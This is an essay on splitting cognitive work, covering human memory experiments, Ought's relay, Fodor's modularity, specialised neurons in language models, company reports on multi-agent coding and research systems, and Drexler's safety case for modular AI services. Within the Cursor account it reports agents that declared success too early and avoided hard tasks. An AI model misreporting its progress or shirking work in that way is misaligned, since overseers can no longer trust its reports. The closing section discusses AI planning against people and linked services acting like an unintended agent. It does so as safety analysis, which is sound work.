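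The limit applies to what people can relate in their heads. With a pencil, they can work out even a four-way interaction as a series of subtractions. Sixteen bars give eight differences, those give four differences of differences, and so on down to one number. That takes 15 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. The experiment therefore measures the largest piece that people can handle mentally, which can be much smaller than the largest problem they can solve with notes.

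Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that memory is limited in how many items a person can keep active, and that reasoning has a related limit on the number of relationships between those items. Yen and colleagues found a loosely similar contrast between recall and state tracking in language models, but the numbers aren't comparable because a model can keep thousands of items in context.

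### Choosing pieces that fit in memory

Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, studied how people choose pieces when a problem is too big to hold in mind. They used Minesweeper, a game in which each number on an open square gives the count of mines hidden in the neighbouring squares. Suppose that five covered squares, *a* to *e*, lie in a row. A 1 below *b* means that exactly one of *a*, *b* and *c* has a mine, and a 2 below *d* means that exactly two of *c*, *d* and *e* do. Four arrangements satisfy both clues:

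- mines in *c* and *d*
- mines in *c* and *e*
- mines in *a*, *d* and *e*
- mines in *b*, *d* and *e*

Their model of a human player adds one clue at a time and keeps a list of the arrangements that are still possible. With *v* squares and *n* possible arrangements, storing the list takes

log₂ C(2^*v*, *n*) bits

where C counts the ways of choosing *n* arrangements from all 2^*v*. The first clue alone leaves three of eight arrangements, which takes 5.8 bits. Both clues together leave four of 32, which takes 15.1. In the fit to human play, the memory limit came out at 13.8 bits, so the model would tend to forget an arrangement here. If it forgets the one with mines in *c* and *d*, the remaining three all have a mine in *e*, and the model wrongly concludes that *e* must be a mine.

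The model also estimates how much it is likely to forget. It values adding a clue at

information gained − β_O × information lost − β_T × time taken

and gives a value of zero to clearing its memory and starting elsewhere. It therefore tends to leave a region once the expected losses outweigh the gain.

In the first experiment, 114 people solved twelve boards one square at a time, in an order the researchers chose. The analysis excluded 11 of them. Half of each person's boards used an order designed to put little strain on memory, and the other half used a more demanding one. All players saw the right answer after each square, but it stayed visible for only some of them. Accuracy started lower with the demanding order. The two groups were about equally accurate at the start, when there was little to remember. As they went on, people who could still see the earlier answers stayed as accurate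 or improved, while those who couldn't became less accurate.

In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order but could see the numbers only through a three-by-three window moved with a mouse. They marked 92 per cent of squares correctly on average. The model predicted their play better than versions that had unlimited memory, did not account for their own forgetting or did not penalize time. The version with unlimited memory predicted it worst. The figure of 13.8 bits is less informative than this ranking, because it depends on this way of counting arrangements and because the window forced players to remember clues they would normally see.

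These results suggest the best size for a piece depends on how its parts are connected. Anchan and Sen's formula gives a single chunk size for a whole ledger because every entry adds about the same amount of text. In Minesweeper, a player can deal with two distant clues separately and forget each one afterwards, but two overlapping clues may be too much to handle together. The order of the pieces and having somewhere to write down the answers also matter. An agent that saves its results in files has the same advantage as the players who could see their earlier answers.

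People also seem to favour pieces they can reuse. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, had participants program a robot to switch on all the lights on a grid. The programs consisted of simple actions, such as walking and turning, and could include up to four subroutines, named sequences the main program can call repeatedly. One puzzle takes 18 actions, but the program needs only 13 instructions if the participant puts "walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" into a subroutine and calls it three times.

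The participants favoured programs with fewer instructions and routes with fewer actions, but these two preferences didn't fully explain their choices. They more often wrote a program that called one subroutine three times than an alternative that called one only twice, although neither preference favoured it. Correa and colleagues explained this with a model in which each use of a subroutine makes another use more likely, and it predicted the programs best. The task may account for some of this preference for reuse, since a finished subroutine is visible on the screen. Still, reuse is a benefit of decomposition that the two taxes leave out. The models that Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained similarly benefited from reusing their programs on longer inputs.

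### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research organisation, wanted to know how much people could achieve if each of them worked on only a small piece and didn't know the overall goal. Its factored cognition project began with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question, but can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. That adds up to about 25 hours of thinking, or about 2,500 hours if each copy also has 100 assistants. The question is how much of what one person can do in 2,500 hours could still be done in 15-minute pieces. Ought was interested in short, explicit steps partly because developers could record them and train AI systems to imitate them.

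In late 2018, Ought tested a related idea with a relay. It recruited 103 volunteer programmers to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of math problems that require some programming, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, and then a player who had seen none of the earlier work took over.

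The players started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. According to the organisers, one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 puzzles. The comparison is rough, because the organisers had no control group of people working alone, and 15 of the 40 puzzles had chains of five people or fewer.

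In one failed attempt, 41 people took turns on a puzzle, and a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end because nobody found it in their ten minutes. In others, the notes grew so long that players had little time left to work. One player recalled receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read what others had tried. If reading takes *r* minutes, each turn contributes only 10 − *r* minutes of work. An hour's work then takes eight turns when *r* is 2, 30 when *r* is 8, and is impossible when *r* is 10. The ledger chain avoided this problem because its notes had a fixed length.

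The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained next step. One such step was writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no understanding of the rest of the puzzle. Some players began to label their notes so that others could see what to skip, and some used their turns to tidy the document.

Ought concluded that people could solve some problems this way, but that with inexperienced players it was probably less efficient than one person working alone. It left open whether practice would help. One of the organisers later commented that the result revealed little about factored cognition in general, because the difficulty could have come from the choice of puzzles, the players or the software. That seems right, since the players saw the original puzzle and inherited everyone's notes. The relay therefore tested a chain of handoffs, whereas the thought experiment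 describes a tree of separate questions in which nobody has to read the whole history.

Ought discontinued the relay. In 2019 it ran experiments with Mosaic, software that arranges subtasks in a tree and shows each person only one of them. By 2022 it was publishing tools for building programs out of language model calls, with models doing the subtasks that people had done before.

### Parts that keep listening

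*Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduces a series of essays on the theory behind Ought's work. The series includes the proposal, described earlier, to judge a decomposition by how much complexity it hides. A reader objected in the comments on that proposal that human thinking doesn't work by passing reports.

One way to picture a person's understanding is as many small routines running in parallel, most of which do nothing until a situation arises where they apply. A programmer can work with the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other routines are ready to flag the exceptions, such as file paths and user interfaces. A good meeting works similarly. Someone who tried an idea last week without success may sit silently until a colleague suggests it, and then speak up. Factored cognition, by contrast, is like a meeting where each participant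 presents a report and leaves, so they can't contribute if their knowledge becomes relevant later.

Harth agreed that this was a problem but replied that it might be solvable. Harth also thought the description matched the experience of working on a hard question. People can deliberately break a question into smaller ones, but the answers to those tend to just appear. If so, ordinary thinking combines deliberate decomposition with the parallel recognition that the reader described.

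A better reply is that the reader's two examples are different. Any competent programmer or capable language model working on a piece knows that file paths vary between operating systems, and can use that knowledge whenever a file path comes up. The failed attempt from last week is something one person learned on this project, and that knowledge is lost when they leave. The objection is therefore strongest for work such as debugging and research, where much of the useful knowledge comes from the work itself, and weak for a job like translating a manual page by page. This distinction fits the advantage of longer histories in *EdgeBench*, which measures learning from experience.

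A designer could also keep every agent available after it finishes its piece. Each agent would retain its context, receive short announcements from the others and respond only when it had something to add. With 20 agents and 100 announcements, this takes about 2,000 extra model calls, compared with about 120 for the entire ledger chain. That may be worthwhile when missing a warning would do serious harm, but it uses up much of the computation that splitting was supposed to save.

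### Fodor on perception and belief

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general version of this argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought that perception consists of modules, which are fast, specialised systems with access to only limited information. His standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion persists even after the viewer measures the lines, so the visual system apparently can't use what the viewer now knows. Fodor called this restriction informational encapsulation.

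Fodor argued that forming beliefs is not modular, for two reasons. First, evidence for a belief can come from anywhere. Nobody can rule out in advance that a fact about plants will matter to a theory in astronomy. Fodor called this property isotropy. Second, we judge beliefs partly by how well they fit with everything else we believe. If two explanations account for the same observations, we may prefer the one that makes our overall view of the world simpler, and a module with access to only some of our beliefs could not make that comparison. Fodor called this property Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. He concluded that cognitive science had made little progress on general reasoning because such reasoning is not modular.

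Critics replied that Fodor based this account on science, in which thousands of people compare evidence over many years. One person forming a belief in a few seconds considers far less. Halford's results support this reply, since someone who can relate only about four variables at once can't weigh a hypothesis against all their other beliefs. But people sometimes find a relevant fact in an unexpected place, and a theory of reasoning has to explain how.

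Peter Carruthers, in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), suggests that a system could have access to every belief but use quick rules to consult only a few at a time. This makes the search manageable, but the rules still have to pick out the right beliefs, which was the original difficulty. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005), argue that no central process needs to search. Instead, many specialised processes run in parallel, each responds if the information being broadcast to all of them is relevant to it, and the winner of a competition broadcasts next. This is very close to the meeting in the reader's objection. Their account explains isotropy well but is weaker on how people judge simplicity, because no single process has access to the whole set of beliefs.

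Some psychologists also question the other half of Fodor's contrast, arguing that expectations affect what people see. The contrast still helps in deciding how to divide work between AI agents. Extracting the date and total from an invoice needs little outside information, so it is easy to hand off. Diagnosing why a company's accounts don't balance is closer to forming a belief, because the explanation could be in any document. A single agent has something like isotropy within its context, since it can draw on anything there, although the attention tax limits how well it does so.

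### Specialised neurons in language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han and colleagues at MIT looked for specialised parts in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four areas that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. Eight tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested reasoning about physical objects and nine tested reasoning about people.

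Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in certain layers, the researchers calculated

(*z* − *z*′) × *g*

Here *z* and *z*′ are the neuron's activations on the two problems, and *g* is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two problems and that difference affects the answer. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. Qwen2.5-72B has about 2.4 million such neurons, so they selected at most about 2,400 per task.

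To compare two tasks, the researchers divided the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same area and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different areas. If the two sets are the same size, tasks in the same area share about 23 per cent of their top neurons, and tasks in different areas share about 6 per cent. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four areas.

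The contrast depends on how many neurons they select:

| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap within an area | Overlap between areas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of this decline, but chance alone would produce an overlap of less than 3 per cent even in the last row. So the most important neurons are fairly specialised, while the larger group behind them contributes substantially to several areas. Even the top 0.1 per cent is far from separate, since its overlap is much higher than the roughly 0.05 per cent expected by chance.

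### Why GPT-2 lacked the pattern

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It got both problems in a pair right 77 per cent of the time on the language tasks, but only 3 to 9 per cent on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It usually preferred the same answer for both problems. Its neurons showed a division between language and reasoning, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning.

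This result helps to rule out the possibility that the four groups came from neurons that respond to a problem's topic, such as objects in physical problems or feelings in social ones. GPT-2 also represents the meanings of these words, yet it lacked the finer groups. Direct comparisons of the prompts' wording also did not fully explain the overlap in the larger models.

It is much weaker evidence that modularity makes a model good at reasoning. A neuron scores highly only if it helps the model distinguish the two problems in a pair, so few neurons will score highly in a model that can't distinguish them. The method also scores only about 37,000 neurons in GPT-2, so the top 0.1 per cent is about 37. A series of increasingly capable models would be a better test, because researchers could see whether the division appears before, after or together with the ability to solve the tasks.

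### What happens when the neurons are changed

The scores only estimate a neuron's influence, so the researchers also changed the neurons directly. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on a problem from a different task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same area and 2.5 points when they weren't. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where the difference wasn't statistically significant.

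This intervention does more than remove information, because it supplies evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried setting the neurons to their average values, which removes the information without pointing to another answer. These are the falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Area of the changed neurons | Misleading values, same area | Misleading values, other areas | Average values, same area | Average values, other areas |
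|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The neurons still mattered most in their own area, but the model kept most of its accuracy without them. The top 0.1 per cent are among the neurons that matter most for physics or arithmetic, but other neurons can evidently do much of the same work.

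Larger changes have more visible effects. In a single example, the researchers asked the same model how a hot car would affect a rubber band left inside, and set the top 5 per cent of neurons for one area to zero. The model gave correct physics with grammatical mistakes when it lost the language neurons, and grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when it lost the physical reasoning neurons.

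### What location does and doesn't show about reasoning

Specialised neurons can use one another's results, so they are not necessarily modules in Fodor's sense. In a transformer, each layer reads a list of numbers for every token and adds its own output to that list, so later layers can use anything earlier neurons added. The top neurons for all four areas were also mostly in the same middle and later layers. A network can therefore have specialised neurons and still reason in an integrated way.

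Overlap between sets of neurons also doesn't measure near-decomposability, which Simon defined by how strongly the parts interact. Two sets with no neurons in common could still exchange information constantly. *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability* (Golechha and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this by grouping neurons according to the connections between them, and found that ordinary trained networks form heavily entangled clusters. This is compatible with the MIT results, since specialised neurons can have many connections to the rest of the network.

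Each task also mostly tests a single kind of reasoning, but some text requires several at once. Han and colleagues give the example of the end of a detective novel, where a model may need to exclude suspects, understand their motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through a window to predict the next word. Experiments on problems like this could show how much information passes between the specialised neurons, which a designer would need to know before giving each kind of reasoning to a separate agent.

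Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because brains and language models developed it under different pressures. Neurons use a lot of energy, so the brain benefits from using only a few for each task, but training doesn't penalize a language model for using many. The researchers think interference is a more likely cause in both cases. If the same neurons handled every kind of problem, the signals for one could corrupt those for another, and learning something new in one area could damage what the system had learned elsewhere.

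That explanation is plausible, but the two cases aren't fully independent. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up divisions that exist in human thought and writing. The study also began with four areas taken from neuroscience, which makes it better at detecting a human-like division than a different one.

### Networks trained to be modular

Some developers build the division in from the start. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, so the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. The main aim is to save computation, and the experts don't have to correspond to recognisable kinds of reasoning. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), AlKhamissi and colleagues trained experts to specialise as brain networks do. According to Han and colleagues, this preserved performance on reasoning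 tasks and made the model easier to interpret and steer. Golechha and colleagues instead penalised connections between clusters during training, which produced smaller and more separate circuits.

The result from AlKhamissi and colleagues suggests that specialisation inside a network need not reduce its ability. But it doesn't show how much is lost when separate agents do the specialised work. The experts in such a model add their outputs to a shared list of numbers, and attention still connects all the tokens, so one expert's output never has to be condensed into a few hundred words for the next. A closer comparison would limit how much information the experts could exchange and measure how quickly accuracy fell as the limit tightened.

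## What developers report from systems in use

Companies that build AI agents have described how they divide work on projects much larger than those in most experiments. These accounts are best read as case reports, because each company chose its own task and measure of success and sells the kind of system it describes.

### Searching in parallel

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's web research feature. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, usually three to five, which search at the same time in separate contexts and send back only what they found. The lead agent reads their findings and decides whether to start more searches. When it has enough, another agent adds the citations.

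On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 working alone. That is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, so it could mean a rise from 10 to 19 per cent or from 50 to 95. In one example, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and never found the answer. This task is very easy to divide because each company's board can be looked up separately.

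The team also used far more tokens than the single agent. Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which is nearly a fourfold difference between the two. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 per cent. The 80 per cent figure can't be applied to the 90.2 per cent gain, which came from a different test, but Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. It doesn't report how a single agent would do with the same number of tokens, and many apparent gains disappeared in experiments that made this comparison.

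Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system divided the work badly. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When it told three subagents to research the semiconductor shortage without further instructions, one investigated the 2021 car chip shortage and the other two both studied current supply chains. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits. Anthropic also suggests that subagents save long results in files and pass on a reference, so that the lead agent doesn't have to restate them.

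Anthropic sells its models by the token, so it benefits if customers adopt systems that use 15 times as many tokens. But it also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. That warning could reduce the company's revenue, which makes it more credible than the gain it reported.

### Decisions that nobody has made yet

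A day earlier, *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) had made a stronger case against teams of coding agents. Yan co-founded Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. In Yan's example, a user asks for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, and one subagent builds the background while another builds the bird. The first might produce scenery that belongs in Super Mario Bros., and the second a bird that moves incorrectly. Giving both the full history of the task would help them understand it, but they could still choose clashing visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing.

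Yan concludes that every action contains implicit decisions, and that agents working in parallel will make conflicting ones. This problem differs from the handoff tax in the ledger experiment, where the missing figure already existed and a better note would have included it. In Yan's case, nobody has chosen a visual style before the work is divided, so even a perfect note couldn't include one. Yan therefore recommends a single agent that works through the task in order. When its context fills up, a separate model summarises the history, which Yan admits is hard to get right.

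This argument drew on experience, without measurements, and supported the way Cognition had built its product. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a later session with Yan, compares such systems to a game of telephone, in which information disappears as people pass it on. Anthropic used the same comparison when it recommended saving results in files.

The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic's subagents mostly read, and two agents can read the same web page without damaging each other's work, whereas coding agents change shared files, so their edits can conflict. Yan even approved of the subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because at the time they usually answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent.

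### One writer with several advisers

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had begun to use several agents on one task, while still letting only one of them make changes. A separate agent reviews Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes), about 58 per cent of them severe. Devin then uses the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on.

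The review works best when the reviewer has seen none of the coding agent's context. This is an exception to Yan's earlier rule that agents should share as much context as possible. Yan attributes it partly to the attention tax, since the coding agent may have been filling its context for hours. The reviewer also has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question an insecure design that the user mistakenly asked for. Yan doesn't report how many bugs Devin would find if it spent the same number of tokens checking its own work, or how many of the problems the reviewer reports are false alarms.

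Cognition also let a cheap model ask an expensive one for advice. Its own model, SWE-1.5, often failed to recognise when it needed help or what to ask, although Garicano's theory of firms assumes that workers can do both. The arrangement worked better between strong models from different companies, where the choice depended on which model was best at debugging or writing tests. Requests worked best when they gave the adviser a copy of the whole context and a broad question. Cognition had no commercial reason to publicise its own model's weakness, so its report of SWE-1.5's failures is fairly good evidence.

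For larger jobs, a manager Devin now divides the work among child Devins. Yan lists several problems with this. Managers give overly detailed instructions about code they have little context on, and agents act as if their children share their memory. A child that discovers something important doesn't pass it on to the others unless Cognition builds that in.

Other products use extra agents mainly to check results. Anthropic reports that when Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function in August 2026, subagents reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples and proved the finding again from scratch. They provided redundancy rather than dividing up the original problem. For long tasks, OpenAI's September update to Codex, described earlier, instead helps one agent search its own earlier contexts.

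Yan remains sceptical of large groups of agents that all write code. The best-known demonstrations, a web browser and a C compiler, had simple tests of success that most software projects lack.

### Hundreds of agents and one browser

The browser came from Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had written more than a million lines of code in about a week.

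Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several earlier designs that failed. A single agent lost track of the project and repeatedly declared success too early. Cursor then gave 20 agents equal status and had them coordinate through a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. They spent so long waiting for the lock that they produced only as much as one to three agents would, and they avoided difficult tasks. Cursor next had one agent plan, assign, review and merge everything, and it stopped doing several of these jobs properly.

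In the final design, a planner is responsible for the whole project and can give part of it to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code. It then reports the result, any concerns and any departures from the plan, so a planner can get information it would not have requested.

Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be correct. The requirement had meant that one small error could halt the project while many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote one another's work. The system ran faster when it tolerated a small, steady number of errors that agents would fix later. In the ledger task, by contrast, a single wrong step spoils the result. Multiplying success rates across steps therefore overstates the harm from handoffs when later agents can repair mistakes.

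Fortune (2026) called the browser project buggy, incomplete and expensive. The programmer Simon Willison managed to build and run the browser, and found that pages looked mostly correct, with faults such as badly styled buttons on Google's homepage.

### Comparing two ways to coordinate

In July, Cursor ran a more informative test, which Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. An old and a new version of the system each tried to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and weren't told about the tests used to grade their work. Both versions used the same models and had the same time limit.

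| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed at the four-hour cutoff, range across four model combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts with Grok 4.5 | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file with Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code with Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code needed with Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |

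(Cursor stopped the old Grok 4.5 run before it had reached two hours. All four of the new runs eventually passed every test.)

Three of the 54 packages were for SQL, the database's query language, because planners had unknowingly built the same thing. Yan predicted this kind of conflict, and in that run it grew worse as the agents worked. The new system requires planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. That is close to Parnas's advice to give each difficult decision its own module.

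Cursor made many other changes at the same time. Agents record decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, and every new agent reads a short guide that earlier agents wrote. Several kinds of reviewer look for mistakes. We can't tell which of these changes helped most, but the experiment is good evidence that coordination makes a large difference even when the models stay the same. It is much weaker evidence about whether to use a team at all, because Lin gives no graded result for a single agent.

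The cost depended heavily on the models used. Using GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as the workers, the total was $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Claude Fable 5, a more expensive planner, used fewer tokens than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many, so the project cost substantially more. Cursor has an interest in showing that its cheap model is good enough. The full test scores support that conclusion for this task, where a long manual already specified what the program should do.

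### Sixteen agents and the same bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much simpler arrangement. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, at a cost of just under $20,000.

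No agent was in charge. Each session began in a fresh context with notes from earlier sessions, and the agent claimed a task by adding a lock file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second choose another. Locks had failed at Cursor but worked here, probably in part because each task had its own lock, so agents didn't have to queue for one shared file.

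While hundreds of small tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single large test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents helped no more than running one.

Carlini solved this by splitting the kernel's files between two compilers. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler handled the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the agent could give more files to GCC until it found the cause. This let different agents find different bugs. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, so Carlini needed another method to find those.

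An engineer can therefore sometimes change how well a task divides, as Karatsuba did for multiplication. But this solution needed a working compiler to compare against, and no equivalent exists for a new kind of program.

The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. Adding features often broke existing ones. In a review quoted by Willison, the compiler engineer Chris Lattner compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation by a strong team of undergraduates. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models, and the compiler Opus 4.5 wrote couldn't compile any large program. Much of the success therefore came from a better model, whatever the team of agents contributed.

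These accounts don't establish how many agents a project should have. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but this is a poor guide to the best team size. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, so one agent used the fewest tokens for the same job, and this part of the study didn't measure the quality of the software.

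### Handing on a theorem

Handoffs between agents are unusually reliable in mathematics when the proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and about six billion output tokens.

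Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful team used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Each unit of work is for an agent to prove one statement. Once Lean accepts the proof, any other agent can use the theorem without reading or rechecking the proof.

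According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the final proof uses 29,511 theorems, whose proofs contain about 533,000 supporting lemmas, or about 18 per theorem. No other agent needs to know about these lemmas. In the ledger chain, by contrast, an agent could not tell whether the balance in its note was correct.

Lean can't check whether an unproved statement is true, or whether proving it will help, so other agents usually examined each statement before anyone worked on it. They caught several false ones. On the fourth day, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that it depended on a result the project expected to take months. The agents could still mislead one another about the plan, even though they could trust every finished proof.

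The agents also followed a published version of Wiles's argument, so mathematicians had already divided the problem into its main parts. Besides providing the shared graph, the platform made Lean run faster and helped agents find existing theorems, so the graph may explain only part of the success. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, leads the university group that developed Prove2Me and has an interest in its success. Outsiders can run the checker themselves, so they don't have to trust Peng or Anthropic that the proof is correct.

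The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a more famous result but is much less informative about dividing work. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it has 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

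Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and replaced a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Apparently, one reasoner can take a checked proof from another before understanding it.

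But this doesn't show whether Claude worked as one agent or many. Neither does the file count, roughly 175,000 according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, because a single agent can write many files one after another. The proof is therefore not evidence for either decomposition or integrated reasoning.

### Missing comparisons

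None of these developers published a graded run in which one agent had the same budget as the team. For the compiler, that would mean giving a single agent $20,000 to run 2,000 sessions one after another. At the same pace, this would take about 32 weeks instead of two, so the team was clearly faster. But the single agent would not have had 15 others overwriting its changes, and it might have written a better compiler.

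Comparisons between a developer's own failed and successful designs have a similar problem. Cursor switched from Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's models while it was redesigning its browser project, so the improvement may have come as much from the new models as from the new division of work. Zhu and Cai consider first-party reports good evidence of a system's existence, its design and the failures its developers admit, but much weaker evidence for comparing systems fairly or judging whether their performance lasts.

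Readers also see an unrepresentative sample of projects, because a company whose project never works has little reason to write about it. Lin mentioned the old system's struggles with SQLite when announcing the new one's success, and Anthropic described its failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem alongside the finished proof. If agent teams completed only one large project in ten, and 20 companies each tried one, there would still be an 88 per cent chance that at least one company would have a success to publish.

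## Proposals for how to structure capable systems, and their safety

Eric Drexler came to modular AI through worries about safety. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he proposed compressing a superintelligent learner until it contained almost no knowledge of the world, then copying it and teaching each copy one narrow subject. A copy that could design hypersonic aircraft but knew nothing about language or politics would lack the information it needed to plan against people. Developers could link such specialists to solve wider problems.

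### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) expanded this into a general account called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In CAIS, general intelligence is a property of a whole collection of services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a text. One service develops new services, so the collection can grow to cover anything a single general agent could do.

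Drexler expects this to be safer for two reasons. First, a single agent would need goals that lead it to do every useful task and nothing harmful, whereas a service only has to finish its own job. Second, independent services can test and criticise one another, but copies of a general agent might share too much knowledge and purpose to do this effectively.

Drexler's account fits current products quite well. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler observes that systems with many components have since become dominant.

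Drexler expected developers to build broad systems by joining separate components, as a self-driving car combines vision and planning. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. Foundation models also weaken the safety argument, because if the translator, the reviewer and the tester are all one model with different prompts, they lack much of the independence that Drexler's checks require.

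Some critics object more fundamentally that dividing a system into services would either leave out the hardest part of the reasoning or put all of it into one service, which would then be as dangerous as the agent it replaced. *How Lumpy AI Services?* treats Drexler's case as a claim about how lumpy tasks are, meaning whether useful work comes in many small tasks or a few huge ones. That is partly an empirical question, and the experiments described earlier suggest that the answer varies, since financial analysis divided well but planning in Minecraft didn't.

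Drexler accepts in the 2019 report that no clear line separates a safe service from a dangerous agent, and that linked services could begin to act like an agent nobody intended. He had already warned in the 2015 report that safe components could combine into a risky system.

### Small specialists and ordinary programs

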